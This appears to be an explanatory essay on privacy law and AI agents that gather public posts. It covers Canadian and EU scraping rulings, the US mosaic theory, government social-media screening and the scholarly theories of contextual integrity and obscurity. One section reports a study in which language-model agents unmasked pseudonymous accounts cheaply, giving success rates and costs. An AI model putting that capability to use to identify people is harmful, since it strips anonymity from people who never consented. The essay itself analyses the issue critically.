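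In British Columbia, the exception covers personal information in a "publication", including a magazine, book or newspaper. Clearview argued that "publication" included anything on an open web page. In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), Justice Iyer of the Court of Appeal for British Columbia found that the commissioner had reasonably rejected this argument. She reasoned that authors mainly create the content of magazines and books, whereas social media users create their own. A wider exception would also weaken the control people keep over their posts at the source.

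Clearview had agreed to exclude people in Illinois, but it told the British Columbia commissioner, without giving a reason, that it could not do the same for people in that province. It argued that its contact with British Columbia was only incidental because it was indifferent to location. Iyer concluded instead that if Clearview could not leave British Columbia out, then access to the province was essential to its business, and the province's law could apply.

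Alberta's regulation had similar wording, but Justice Feasby reached a different result in 2025. *Privacy, internet scraping and Canadian privacy law* (Sookman, 2025) reproduces long passages of his ruling. Feasby agreed that the regulation, as written, did not cover social media, but he held that this violated freedom of expression because it forced ordinary search engines to get consent from everyone whose details they index. He struck out the reference to magazines, books and newspapers and gave "publication" its ordinary meaning of "something that has been intentionally made public", which includes posts that people put online without using privacy settings.

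The order against Clearview was upheld in Alberta too. Alberta's law also requires a reasonable purpose, and Feasby found that Clearview had none. Sookman, a lawyer who favours a wide exception, thinks the ruling strongly suggests that companies may collect such posts to train AI systems. Blakes' *Alberta court expands scope of the publicly available exception to consent requirement* cautions that the ruling does not permit indiscriminate collection.

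Under Feasby's approach, a company could collect the woman's epilepsy post without asking her, but only for a purpose that a reasonable person would accept. The commissioners objected that Clearview's purposes were unrelated to people's reasons for posting their photographs. A company that gathered patients' posts to sell to insurers would face the same objection, so the exception is narrower than its American counterparts.

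Neither ruling is final. Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada in April to hear the British Columbia case, and the court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) showed the request still pending in June. *Judicial Reviews* (2021, since updated), a page from Alberta's privacy regulator, the OIPC, lists the Alberta appeal for 9 October 2026.

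### What regulators tell platforms and scrapers

In August 2023 twelve privacy authorities, including those of Britain, Canada and Australia, published a joint statement on scraping, addressed mainly to social media companies. They wrote that personal information remains subject to privacy law in most countries even when it is publicly accessible, and that platforms must protect their users from unlawful scraping. They suggested measures such as limiting how many profiles an account can visit in an hour, and warned that mass scraping can count as a data breach that the platform must report. In a follow-up statement in October 2024, sixteen authorities added that platforms must obey the same laws when they train AI models on their own users' posts.

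These statements give platforms a reason besides advertising revenue to block agents. A platform that lets an agent read thousands of profiles at one user's request may have to justify that to a regulator. A platform that only wants to keep out a competitor can cite the same duty to protect personal data.

France's regulator published recommendations on scraping and legitimate interests in June 2025, and Britain's ICO wrote in January 2026 that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy. The EDPB then published its draft in July and took comments on it until 30 October.

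### Would a strict reading outlaw search and research?

Feasby's worry about search engines applies at least as strongly in Europe. Google's index almost certainly contains millions of remarks about named people's illnesses and politics. If one sensitive item brings a whole collection under the ban, neither search engines nor researchers who study public debate on a large scale can operate lawfully.

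In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to search engines, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, a search engine has to act when someone asks it to remove a result, but need not check every page in advance. Consent is only one of six legal bases in the GDPR, whereas it was the only basis the Alberta regulation left to search engines. The GDPR also has an exception to the ban for scientific research, subject to safeguards, and requires EU countries to make allowances for journalism and academic writing.

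This is a good answer for Google and universities but less reassuring for a small company with an agent, because the search engine rule comes from a judgment about search engines and is not in the GDPR. The EDPB would extend it to AI training only where the collection resembles a search engine's, the sensitive data is incidental, the company could not practically have detected that data beforehand, and the company works to keep it from spreading. An agent comparing restaurants that finds a reviewer's mention of her diabetes might meet those conditions. An agent sent to a patients' forum to learn about people's seizures could not, because it was looking for health data.

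Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) also criticises the draft, because the EDPB concedes that companies may not know what they have scraped and cannot easily remove it from a trained model, but does not always adjust its demands to match. Removal is easier for agents, since what they collect usually sits in logs and memory, which their operators can delete.

Canada has not settled the matter for search engines either. Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over ‘right to be forgotten’ case* (2026) reports that the federal privacy commissioner has asked a court to make Google de-list particular results, after Google refused to do so.

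### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would write some of this flexibility into the law. One would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, subject to the balancing test and an unconditional right to object. Another would create an exception for traces of sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite efforts to keep them out. Both refer to operating AI as well as developing it, so they could cover agents. Neither would allow an agent to seek out health information on purpose. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the amendments.

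The Commission also wants to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would count as personal for a particular company only if that company could reasonably identify the person. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint opinion 2/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers not to adopt this change. The change could matter less for agents. A company that stores a pseudonymous forum post might be unable to tell who wrote it, but an agent that can search the rest of the web often could, and the post would then be personal data under either definition.

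## When does collecting public information become monitoring?

An agent that identifies the author of a pseudonymous post usually does so by combining details that reveal little separately, which privacy lawyers call aggregation. Collection becomes monitoring when someone observes a person or group repeatedly or continuously. European data protection law covers both because it applies to each item of personal data from the moment of collection. Both are harder to address under the US Constitution, because police may look at any single public fact and it is hard to explain how a series of permitted observations could add up to a forbidden search.

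### Four weeks of driving

In 2005 police in Washington, DC, suspected a nightclub owner named Antoine Jones of dealing cocaine. Without a valid warrant, they attached a GPS tracker to a Jeep he used and recorded its movements for four weeks. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Jones in 2010, even though under *Knotts* drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in a journey on public roads. It reasoned that a passer-by might see one trip but practically nobody would see them all, and that together they reveal things no single trip can. For example, weekly visits to a clinic suggest that the driver is ill, though a single visit may mean nothing.

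*The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) examines this reasoning, which Kerr had named the mosaic theory in a blog post on the day of the ruling. Judges who follow it consider whether a sequence of police actions amounts to a search as a whole, even if no single action does. Judge David Sentelle disagreed with his colleagues. Lawfare quotes him as saying that a driver's expectation of privacy on the highway is zero, and "The sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero." His argument holds only if the private information lies in the separate trips, whereas the appeals court thought it lay in the pattern they formed.

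All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had searched Jones, but they gave different reasons (Thompson, 2012, *United States v. Jones*). Five relied on the physical attachment of the tracker. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the other four, relied on the length of the tracking. He wrote that people should expect short-term monitoring on public streets but not, in most investigations, longer GPS monitoring (quoted in Welty, *The Supreme Court on GPS Tracking*). He reasoned largely that following a car for a month used to take a costly team of officers, so the police rarely did it and people could reasonably assume that nobody was doing it to them.

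Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but went further than Alito in a separate opinion. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *What's the Status of the Mosaic Theory After Jones?* (2012), she would ask whether people expect the government to record and aggregate their movements to learn their politics, religion and sexual habits "more or less at will". Reason quotes her warning that people speak and associate less freely when they know the government may be watching, and that GPS tracking yields intimate information at relatively low cost.

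Both opinions could apply to an agent that reads 12 years of someone's posts in a few minutes, because a detective would once have needed weeks to do that. But someone who posts on an open page wants readers, whereas a driver does not set out to publish a route. A judge could reasonably give weight to either the agent's speed or the poster's wish for readers.

### Baltimore from the air

In 2020 the Baltimore police tested a programme that photographed the city from planes. Yu, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which filed a brief against the programme, says the planes covered 90% of the city for about 12 hours a day over six months. Each person on the ground appeared as a dot. When a serious violent crime occurred, analysts could follow the dots near the scene backwards and forwards in time.

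A panel of the Fourth Circuit first found that the Baltimore police's aerial surveillance was not a search, partly because nobody could recognise a person from a dot. The full court then disagreed (*En Banc Court Shoots Down Aerial Surveillance Program*, 2021), by eight votes to seven (ABA Journal, *Spy plane surveillance violates Fourth Amendment, en banc appeals court rules*). In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), Chief Judge Roger Gregory held for the majority that looking at the recordings was a search, because the police could make deductions from the whole of people's movements. A dot that leaves a house each morning and returns each night is probably someone who lives there, and the police also had cameras and number plate readers on the ground.

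Baltimore had already ended the programme and deleted most of the recordings. According to Justia's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the court decided the case anyway because the police had kept the data that proved useful.

The programme recorded hundreds of thousands of people whom nobody suspected, and the police could have relaxed their own limits on using the pictures. They still had a serious argument, because Baltimore was recording more than 300 killings a year and analysts were supposed to look only at tracks connected with serious crimes. Judge Paul Niemeyer, dissenting, called the ruling "the most stunning example of judicial overreach that I have ever witnessed", as quoted in MSBA's *Maybe City's Soaring Crime Rates Don't Justify Constant Aerial Surveillance After All*.

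A pseudonymous account resembles one of the dots in Baltimore's aerial surveillance images. It has no name attached, but its posts might include a town, a job, a dog and a bus route, and someone who collects enough of these details may be able to identify its owner.

### When is a mosaic complete?

Kerr thought judges should reject the mosaic theory. They had traditionally asked whether each step of police work was a search on its own. If they consider the steps together, they must decide how many amount to a search, whether a week of GPS tracking counts together with a month of camera footage, and whether two officers' separate enquiries form one mosaic. A warrant for a mosaic would be awkward to write, since it has to describe in advance what the police will examine. Kerr expected judges to need years to answer these questions, by which time the technology would be obsolete. He also worried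 that legislatures would stop writing privacy statutes if they thought judges were handling the problem.

The lower courts gave him some support. Tokson (2020), in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, noted that some had accepted the mosaic theory and others had rejected it. The survey in *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* found that many courts had begun to focus on the type of information the police obtained, which is easier to turn into a clear rule than the amount.

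The Supreme Court took the same course in *Chatrie*, the 2026 geofence case. The government wanted police to be able to obtain some hours of location data without it counting as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, asked whether a six-hour limit would let an officer request data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., and whether separate federal and state investigations of the same crime would get twice as much. The Court avoided these questions by holding that obtaining any amount of this data is a search. Kerr supported the government in *Chatrie*, but he had recommended this kind of solution in 2012, writing that if judges must extend protection, they should declare that certain steps are always searches.

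Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the decision may in practice end the mosaic theory. That is plausible for phone location records, because if the first minute of data is protected, nobody needs to count how many hours the police collected. It is much less plausible for public posts, because reading one open post is not a search, and a rule that made it one would stop detectives from reading what anyone else can read. Someone whose posts the police have compiled therefore can't argue that reading the first one was a search, and still has to rely on the mosaic theory despite all its difficulties.

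In *Chatrie*, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked why following a man digitally for an hour or two invades his privacy when an officer could tail him for the same time without a warrant. Kagan answered that the police choose their two hours from a complete record. This only partly applies to public posts. Officials can also choose from an archive of posts in hindsight, but the archive holds only what people decided to publish.

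### A protester on the Moscow metro

European human rights law avoids the question of how much public information must be combined before collecting it becomes monitoring. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester facing prison. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel. They took screenshots, worked out who he was and collected footage from the metro's cameras. A week after the journey they arrested him in the metro, and a court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. Glukhin said the police had used facial recognition to identify and find him.

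In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's freedom of expression and his right to respect for private life, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. The court accepted that the pictures the police used came from a public channel and showed a public place. But the police had collected and stored information about a particular man and used it against him, and under the court's case law that can interfere with private life wherever the information came from.

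The court then asked whether Russia could justify the interference. It accepted that police may use modern technology against crime, but Glukhin had endangered nobody, and Russian law placed few limits on facial recognition. The court might have ruled differently if police had used the same pictures and software to investigate a murder.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment does not require police to justify collecting information unless the collection counts as a search. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, officials who build a file on someone must justify it, with stronger reasons for greater intrusions. But nobody can predict exactly how a judge will weigh those reasons. Glukhin probably gained little from the ruling, since Russia had left the Convention in 2022, but it guides courts in the 46 countries that remain. Article 8 applies to governments, so a neighbour's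 agent would fall under data protection law instead.

### What it costs to identify a stranger

Alito argued in *Jones* that the difficulty of monitoring people used to protect them. Recent experiments show how much of that difficulty language models remove. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts, or connect two accounts belonging to one person. Earlier methods mostly needed structured data, such as lists of film ratings, but these models worked from ordinary posts.

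The researchers needed to know the right answers without exposing people who wanted to stay anonymous. For some tests, they chose people who had openly linked their account on Hacker News, a technology discussion site, to their LinkedIn profile, then removed the link and other direct identifiers. For others, they divided one Reddit user's posts into two sets and treated them as separate accounts. After removing some identifying details, they also tried transcripts of interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published.

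| Task | People sought | Correctly identified | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a Hacker News user by searching the web | 338 | 226 | 25 wrong names |
| Name an interviewed scientist by searching the web | 33 | 9 | 2 wrong names |
| Match a LinkedIn profile to one of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45% | 1% of matches |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in a general film forum to posts in specialist ones | 9,781 | 2.8% | 1% of matches |
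| Match a Reddit user's earlier comments to later ones | 5,000 | About a third | 1% of matches |

The numbers in the first two rows do not add up to the total because the agent could decline to answer when it was not confident. The scientists are the only people in the table whom someone had tried to anonymise. The researchers had to judge the scientists' matches by hand, so they could not be certain of the nine. The web searches cost between $1 and $4 per person. Lermen and colleagues compare this with hours of work by a human investigator, and they think the models mainly make existing detective work cheaper.

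People who wrote more were easier to identify. In the film forums, when the researchers accepted one wrong match in ten, they identified 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. If the woman with epilepsy posted under a pseudonym, an agent would probably have learned little from her first post, but it might be able to identify her from five years of posts about her town, her work and her medication.

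A search can also name the wrong person, and this becomes more likely when most of the people sought are not in the database at all. Lermen and colleagues express the share of matches that are correct as

```
correct share = pR / (pR + pW + (1 − p)F)
```

Here p is the share of the people sought who are in the database. Of those people, R is the share the program identifies correctly, and W is the share it matches to someone else. Among the people sought who are not in the database, F is the share the program matches to someone.

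Suppose a program searches a database for a list of people. It correctly matches half of those who are in the database and never matches them to the wrong person, but it returns a false match for 1% of those who aren't. If half the people sought are in the database, 98% of its matches are right. If only one in a thousand is, about 5% are right, and the rest identify the wrong person. An operator can reduce these mistakes by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 has a match, their method could find about 9% of those who do while keeping 90% of its matches correct.

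They conclude that pseudonyms no longer give meaningful protection. The 226 successes probably overstate the danger to someone who is hiding, because people who publish a link to their LinkedIn profile have little reason to be careful about what else they reveal. Two halves of one account also resemble each other more than two accounts that a person keeps apart. The models may have seen some of the posts in training, although the researchers note that results improved when the models reasoned for longer, which memory alone does not explain. The results may also understate the current danger, because the tests used models from 2025 and stronger ones have appeared since.

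The researchers withheld their code, their exact prompts and their processed data. They expect AI companies to have trouble blocking such searches, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or comparing. They suggest that platforms limit how quickly anyone can collect users' posts and restrict bulk downloads.

### Governments that read social media

Officials have good reasons to read public posts. A visa officer has to judge whether an applicant is telling the truth, and the applicant's online profile can contradict the visa application. Some attackers also announce their plans. In September 2017 a YouTube commenter wrote that he was going to be a professional school shooter. A viewer told the FBI, which closed the matter without identifying him. Five months later he killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. An AI agent that can connect an account to a person might have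 prevented the shooting.

The US government has moved from reading particular accounts towards screening whole populations. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to review the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, looking for apparent support for Hamas. That August the department said it was reviewing all 55 million people who held valid US visas. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations, also planned that year to have contractors search social media around the clock.

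Even a low error rate produces many false matches when a program screens millions of people. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of 55 million visa holders, officials would have 550,000 innocent people to examine. Language models also have to classify a post as a threat, a joke or a quotation, and judge whether criticism of a war amounts to support for a terrorist group. In 2017, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department's early trials of social media screening lacked criteria for measuring whether they worked.

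The lawsuits rely mainly on the First Amendment and so avoid the question of whether reading public posts is a search. In October 2025 three unions, including the United Auto Workers, sued in a federal court in New York. Their complaint alleges that the government uses AI to scan posts by visa holders and permanent residents for opinions it dislikes. It also alleges that union members have deleted posts or stopped writing, which is the harm Sotomayor described in *Jones*.

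The government has argued in such disputes that officials may read what everyone can read, and that it has wide powers over who may stay in the country. Courts have long accepted both arguments to a considerable degree, but the arguments are weaker when officials punish people for lawful opinions.

In September 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled after a trial in a related case that the government had unlawfully targeted foreign students and academics for deportation because of their pro-Palestinian speech. An official had testified that analysts worked from more than 5,000 profiles on Canary Mission, a website that compiles files on activists. In January 2026 Young granted protection only to members of the academic associations that had sued. His ruling concerned what officials did with the profiles and did not forbid officials to look at them.

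### Records that agencies buy

Agencies can combine public posts with records bought from data brokers, which sell data on where phones have been and which websites people have visited. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it had bought phone location data that included Americans and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it bought. Advisers to the Director of National Intelligence warned in a report declassified in 2023 that commercial data now covers nearly everyone and is as sensitive as information that agencies once had to collect through wiretaps or surveillance of chosen targets.

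Agencies argue that they should be able to buy the same data that advertisers and foreign governments can buy, and that buying it is quick, which matters when a child is missing. The objection is that the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government because of its power over people, and that power is the same whether it demands a record or buys it.

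The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have required a court order for many of these purchases. The House of Representatives passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Montana passed its own restriction in 2025. Members of both parties in Congress tried again in 2026, during the debate on renewing a foreign surveillance law. In July, after *Chatrie* had strengthened their case, Laperruque and Ringrose were still urging Congress to act.

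### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department openly disputed whether AI may combine such records. Anthropic's Claude was already in use on the department's classified networks under a contract worth up to $200 million. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to obtain AI on terms that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

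Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the first restriction in a statement on 26 February, during the contract negotiation. He pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued, in line with the mosaic theory, that powerful AI can assemble these scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

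The Defense Department answered that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. The second point is strong. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and an army can't easily plan around a supplier that may object in the middle of an operation. But the first point does not address Amodei's complaint that much of what he feared is legal. A clause that permits any lawful use allows such purchases and analysis until Congress or the courts forbid them.

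On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department the same day. After criticism, OpenAI announced added wording that ruled out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. This suggests that Anthropic and the department could have written a limit on aggregation into a contract, though outsiders cannot easily check whether an agency follows such a limit on a classified network.

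Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. Both courts were examining how the government had treated a supplier, so neither had to decide whether the Constitution limits what an agency may learn by using AI to analyze records it has bought.

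## What do scholars and surveys say people may expect online?

Amodei's complaint that harmless records can add up to a harmful picture draws on an idea that privacy scholars had developed for decades. They argue that information can be publicly visible without being open to every use. American judges have mostly kept to two categories, public and private, but several scholars have proposed finer distinctions. Surveys suggest that ordinary people also see more than two categories, although their answers depend a good deal on how researchers ask the question.

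### Three meanings of "public"

In 2016 Danish researchers released data they had scraped on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including answers to questions about drug use and sexual preferences. They did nothing to hide who the users were. When people objected on Twitter, one of the researchers answered that the data was already public.

In *The Public Information Fallacy*, Hartzog (2019) treats this reply as typical and complains that nobody who gives it knows what "public" means. He finds three senses in American law. In one, the word describes a fact about the information, such as that anyone could reach it, that many people know it or that it matters to society. Information can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. Anyone can open the epilepsy thread, but hardly anyone has, and the woman's seizure is of no interest to society.

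Other people use "public" to mean "not private". Hartzog points out that a judge who uses the word this way cannot also give it as the reason something is not private, because that would be circular.

The last sense covers information that an authority has designated as public, as legislatures do with property registers and court files. Hartzog thinks this is the most concrete of the three, because someone has at least considered the risks before opening the records. Nobody had considered those risks for the OkCupid answers.

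The confusion affects the tort of public disclosure of private facts, where "public" has separate meanings for the audience, for facts already open to view and for matters of legitimate concern. Hartzog wants judges and legislators to say which meaning they are using and to defend it as a choice about values. When they decide how public something is, he wants them to consider how hard the information was to find and whether the person had shared it in a relationship of trust.

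### Contextual integrity and the support group

Nissenbaum's contextual integrity was already an alternative to the two categories. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that watching people in public can violate their privacy because every setting, including a street, has norms about who may learn what. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, summarised the two kinds of norm in this first version. Norms of appropriateness cover what is fitting to reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution cover where the information may go afterwards.

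*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) gives a later, more exact version of the theory. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, and a flow is appropriate if it follows the legitimate norms of its context. Privacy in this sense has little to do with secrecy. A patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy, because patients are supposed to tell doctors such things. Nissenbaum says a complete description of a flow must specify five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information passes from sender to recipient.

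Suppose the woman with epilepsy posts about her seizure in an online support group. A data company's agent copies the post, and the company sells it to the delivery firm she works for.

| Parameter | In the support group | In the sale to her employer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman | A data company she has never heard of |
| Recipient | Other patients | Her manager |
| Subject | The woman, as a patient | The woman, as an employee |
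| Type of information | An experience with an illness | A fact about her fitness for work |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, in return for other people's stories | For money, without her knowledge |

Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, list four steps: identify the context, describe the flow of information, find the norms that apply, and compare the flow with those norms. The comparison is easy here because every parameter of the flow has changed, if one counts the role in which the woman appears, even though the words of the post have not. Nissenbaum would call the sale a prima facie violation.

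She would then weigh the new flow against the old norms at three levels, since a theory that condemned every new flow would rule out useful ones too. The first level is the interests of the people affected. The woman could lose her job, and the firm has a serious interest in not sending out a driver who may have a seizure at the wheel. The second is ethical and political values, such as other people's safety on the road and fairness to an employee judged on a file she can't see or correct.

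The third level is unique to Nissenbaum's theory and concerns the purposes of the context. Patients join such a group to get candid advice. If they thought employers were buying the posts, some would lie and others would leave. Nissenbaum makes the same argument about patients who fear that their doctors will break confidentiality. This harm to the group counts heavily against the sale, and the firm's worry about safety does not justify it, because the firm could ask its drivers for a medical certificate. Nissenbaum accepts, however, that doctors may have to report an infectious disease against a patient's wishes, because controlling disease is one of the purposes of medicine.

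The same method gives a different answer for a different agent. If a newly diagnosed patient joins the group and has an agent summarise what members say about a drug's side effects, the recipient is another patient and the summary serves the group's purpose. But the posts also reach the agent's maker, and members might reasonably mind that. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for what the recipient does with the information, and she is increasingly inclined to agree. This parameter would matter a great deal for agents, because a company that receives a post to carry out a user's request could later train a model on it.

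Nissenbaum also explains why an agent can change an information flow even when it reads only what a person could read. You can see a passer-by looking at you, but you can't see who is behind a street camera, so the watching is no longer reciprocal, even if the camera sees only what any passer-by could, as its defenders say. Members of a small group can often tell who is taking part, but an agent that reads every thread overnight may leave no sign that they would notice.

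She admits that her theory doesn't handle inferred information well, and that it handles raw data such as mouse clicks even less well, because such data have no evident meaning and so aren't covered by any norm about types of information. Inference is the more pressing problem for an agent that reads posts, because a norm that lets neighbours know a fact may not let them know what an agent infers from it.

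### Obscurity

Most people who post on open pages never make a judgement about norms. They assume that nobody much will look. Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, think the law should take this assumption seriously, because it usually proves right and because people rely on it perhaps more than on anything else to protect themselves online. They define information as obscure if its context lacks one or more of four things that a stranger needs in order to discover or understand it:

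- search visibility, meaning that a search engine can find it;
- unprotected access, meaning that no password or privacy setting stands in the way;
- identification, meaning that something links it to a particular person;
- clarity, meaning that an outsider can understand it.

Obscurity is a matter of degree. Hartzog and Stutzman describe a blog that is almost completely obscure because only invited readers can open it and no search engine lists it. They compare it with a Twitter account that anyone can find but that shows only a first name and a blurred photograph. The account is still slightly obscure because only some readers will know who is writing or what the odder posts refer to.

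AI agents weaken at least three of these protections. An agent can use a forum's own search box to find threads that Google does not list. It can explain a group's abbreviations and private jokes. Lermen and colleagues showed that a model can sometimes identify the person behind a pseudonym for a few dollars. Only access control still works reasonably well, and it fails if a member signs the agent in.

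American law has protected obscurity at least once. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), journalists used the Freedom of Information Act to request the FBI's criminal record of a man whose family business allegedly had links to organised crime. Police stations and courthouses around the country already held the individual entries, many of them open to inspection. The Supreme Court still refused to order disclosure, because a file that gathers the entries reveals more than the scattered originals do. The Court was interpreting a statute about government records, so the woman could not use the decision against a data company.

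Hartzog and Stutzman also suggest remedies that stop short of secrecy. A judge could order a website to hide a page from search engines but leave it online. A contract could impose a duty to maintain obscurity, which would let a person pass information on as long as it remains about as hard to find as before. That duty would work well for agents. An agent could privately tell its user what it read in an obscure thread, but could not post its summary on an open, searchable page.

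If the law protects only what is actually hard to find, it will protect less each time the tools for finding it improve. In *On the Right to Obscurity*, Hartzog and Selinger (2026) avoid this problem by treating obscurity as a right. They ground it in human dignity and would support measures ranging from procedural rules to bans on some kinds of surveillance.

### Would it have spread anyway?

In *A Social Networks Theory of Privacy* (Strahilevitz, 2005), law professor Lior Strahilevitz proposes that judges decide whether information was public or private by asking whether it would have spread widely even if the defendant had done nothing. Under this test, information that would not have spread widely was private, however many people knew it. Sociologists who study how news moves between acquaintances could supply the evidence.

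In the Georgia case *Multimedia WMAZ v. Kubach* (1994), a man with AIDS had told about 60 people he was ill, including relatives, friends, medical staff and members of his support group. He then agreed to appear on television if the station disguised his face, but it did so badly. The state's court of appeals held that he had not made his illness public by telling those 60 people, since they had reason to keep it to themselves. Strahilevitz's test would support the same result, because the news was unlikely to spread from them to the whole of Georgia.

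The test can also hurt the person who complains. Blackman (2010), in *D.C. Circuit Opinion Relies on Social Network Theory of Privacy*, describes a federal case in which an employee accused his employer of disclosing details of an investigation into his conduct. Judge Douglas Ginsburg used Strahilevitz's article against the employee because he had discussed the investigation with his wife, five co-workers and two people elsewhere.

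On this test, the woman's seizure is probably private if she posted about it in a closed group. It may well be private on the open forum too, since one post among thousands by patients was unlikely to reach her employer. Most American judges would give her less protection. The test's answer depends, though, on how information usually spreads. Once many people have agents that look up their neighbours and job applicants, a company could argue that the post would have reached the employer anyway.

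### Scraping and the public interest

These theories started from gossip, street cameras and search engines. In *The Great Scrape*, Solove and Hartzog (2025) apply their criticism of "public" to the bulk collection of data that feeds AI. They conclude that scraping personal data violates nearly all of the principles that most privacy laws share, such as telling people what you collect, limiting it to a stated purpose, taking no more than you need and letting people object. They also observe that most lawsuits over scraping have been between companies, about property and contracts, and that the people whose data is at stake have no voice in them.

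They would have the law treat the scraping of personal data as a form of surveillance that needs a legitimate basis, encourage it where it serves the public interest, and restrict harmful or risky uses. They do not want a ban, because without scraping the web would have no search engines, and journalists and researchers would lose a tool for holding companies and governments to account. They would also make websites responsible for guarding their users' data against scrapers, as part of their duty to keep it secure.

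The two halves of this programme conflict. A website that must keep scrapers out will block researchers as well as data brokers, and its operator will welcome the excuse if the researchers are investigating the website. Solove and Hartzog recognise that walled gardens would be a bad outcome and describe the result they want as an unpleasant compromise.

### What the critics say

The most common complaint about contextual integrity is that it is vague. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, imagines a fair-minded judge trying to apply it in a suit between a customer and a technology company. Nissenbaum lists relevant values, including autonomy, democracy, efficiency, security and the pursuit of wealth, but does not rank them. The judge must also decide what the context is. Nissenbaum compares using a search engine to doing research in a library, but Google could say that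 its users are customers in a shop, and its advertisers might describe the setting in yet another way. Diamantis sees nothing in the theory that makes the customer's description the right one.

Diamantis is more worried about what happens over time. If a judge forbids a practice, the company can bring it back in a slightly different form. If a judge allows it, people get used to it, and after some years it becomes one of the norms judges use to assess the next practice. So the side that can afford to keep litigating gains ground. He grants that every other theory may be worse.

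Nissenbaum partly anticipates this. She gives established norms the benefit of the doubt because she thinks they usually represent a compromise a society has already reached between competing interests. She concedes that they may instead reflect what powerful people wanted, and hopes that weighing interests, values and purposes will expose such cases. That is a fair answer where old norms exist, as in medicine. It helps less with agents, because people have not yet settled what an agent may do in a forum, and the companies releasing agents now will strongly influence what comes to seem normal.

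Other critics fear for free speech. The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in 2000 that a right to control information about yourself is, in practice, a right to stop other people from speaking about you. In the *Reporters Committee* case, for example, the court put the privacy of a man with alleged ties to organised crime ahead of journalists' request for information. Researchers have a similar worry about requiring consent. Someone who studies what patients write about a drug may discover a side effect that its maker missed, but could never get consent from ten thousand pseudonymous authors. Those who refused might also differ from those who agreed, which would distort the findings.

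The OkCupid researcher's defence is stronger than he made it sound. If anyone may read a page, the rule is clear to everyone. The author chooses the audience, and readers don't have to guess at norms before opening a link. Kerr's rule for computer trespass has the same advantage. For most of what agents do, such as checking a restaurant's reviews or a politician's statements, the defence is right.

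The argument that people chose to make information public is weaker for collections of facts about private people. Some of those facts come from relatives or default settings, so their subjects never chose an audience. Even careful authors can't foresee every use of what they post. Hartzog and Stutzman mention people who uploaded photographs before websites could search for faces. The rules for reading information can also differ from the rules for compiling and selling it. Illinois, for example, restricts faceprints but not the photographs they are made from.

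### What people tell researchers

For a long time, judges applying the *Katz* test guessed what people expected. In *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Autonomy in Fourth Amendment Cases*, Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher (1993) had 217 people rate 50 kinds of police investigation from 0 (not intrusive) to 100 (extremely intrusive). Participants rated searching the foliage in a public park lowest and a body cavity search at the border highest. They rated an officer reading someone's bank records, which *Miller* had left unprotected, at about 72, higher than frisking a person.

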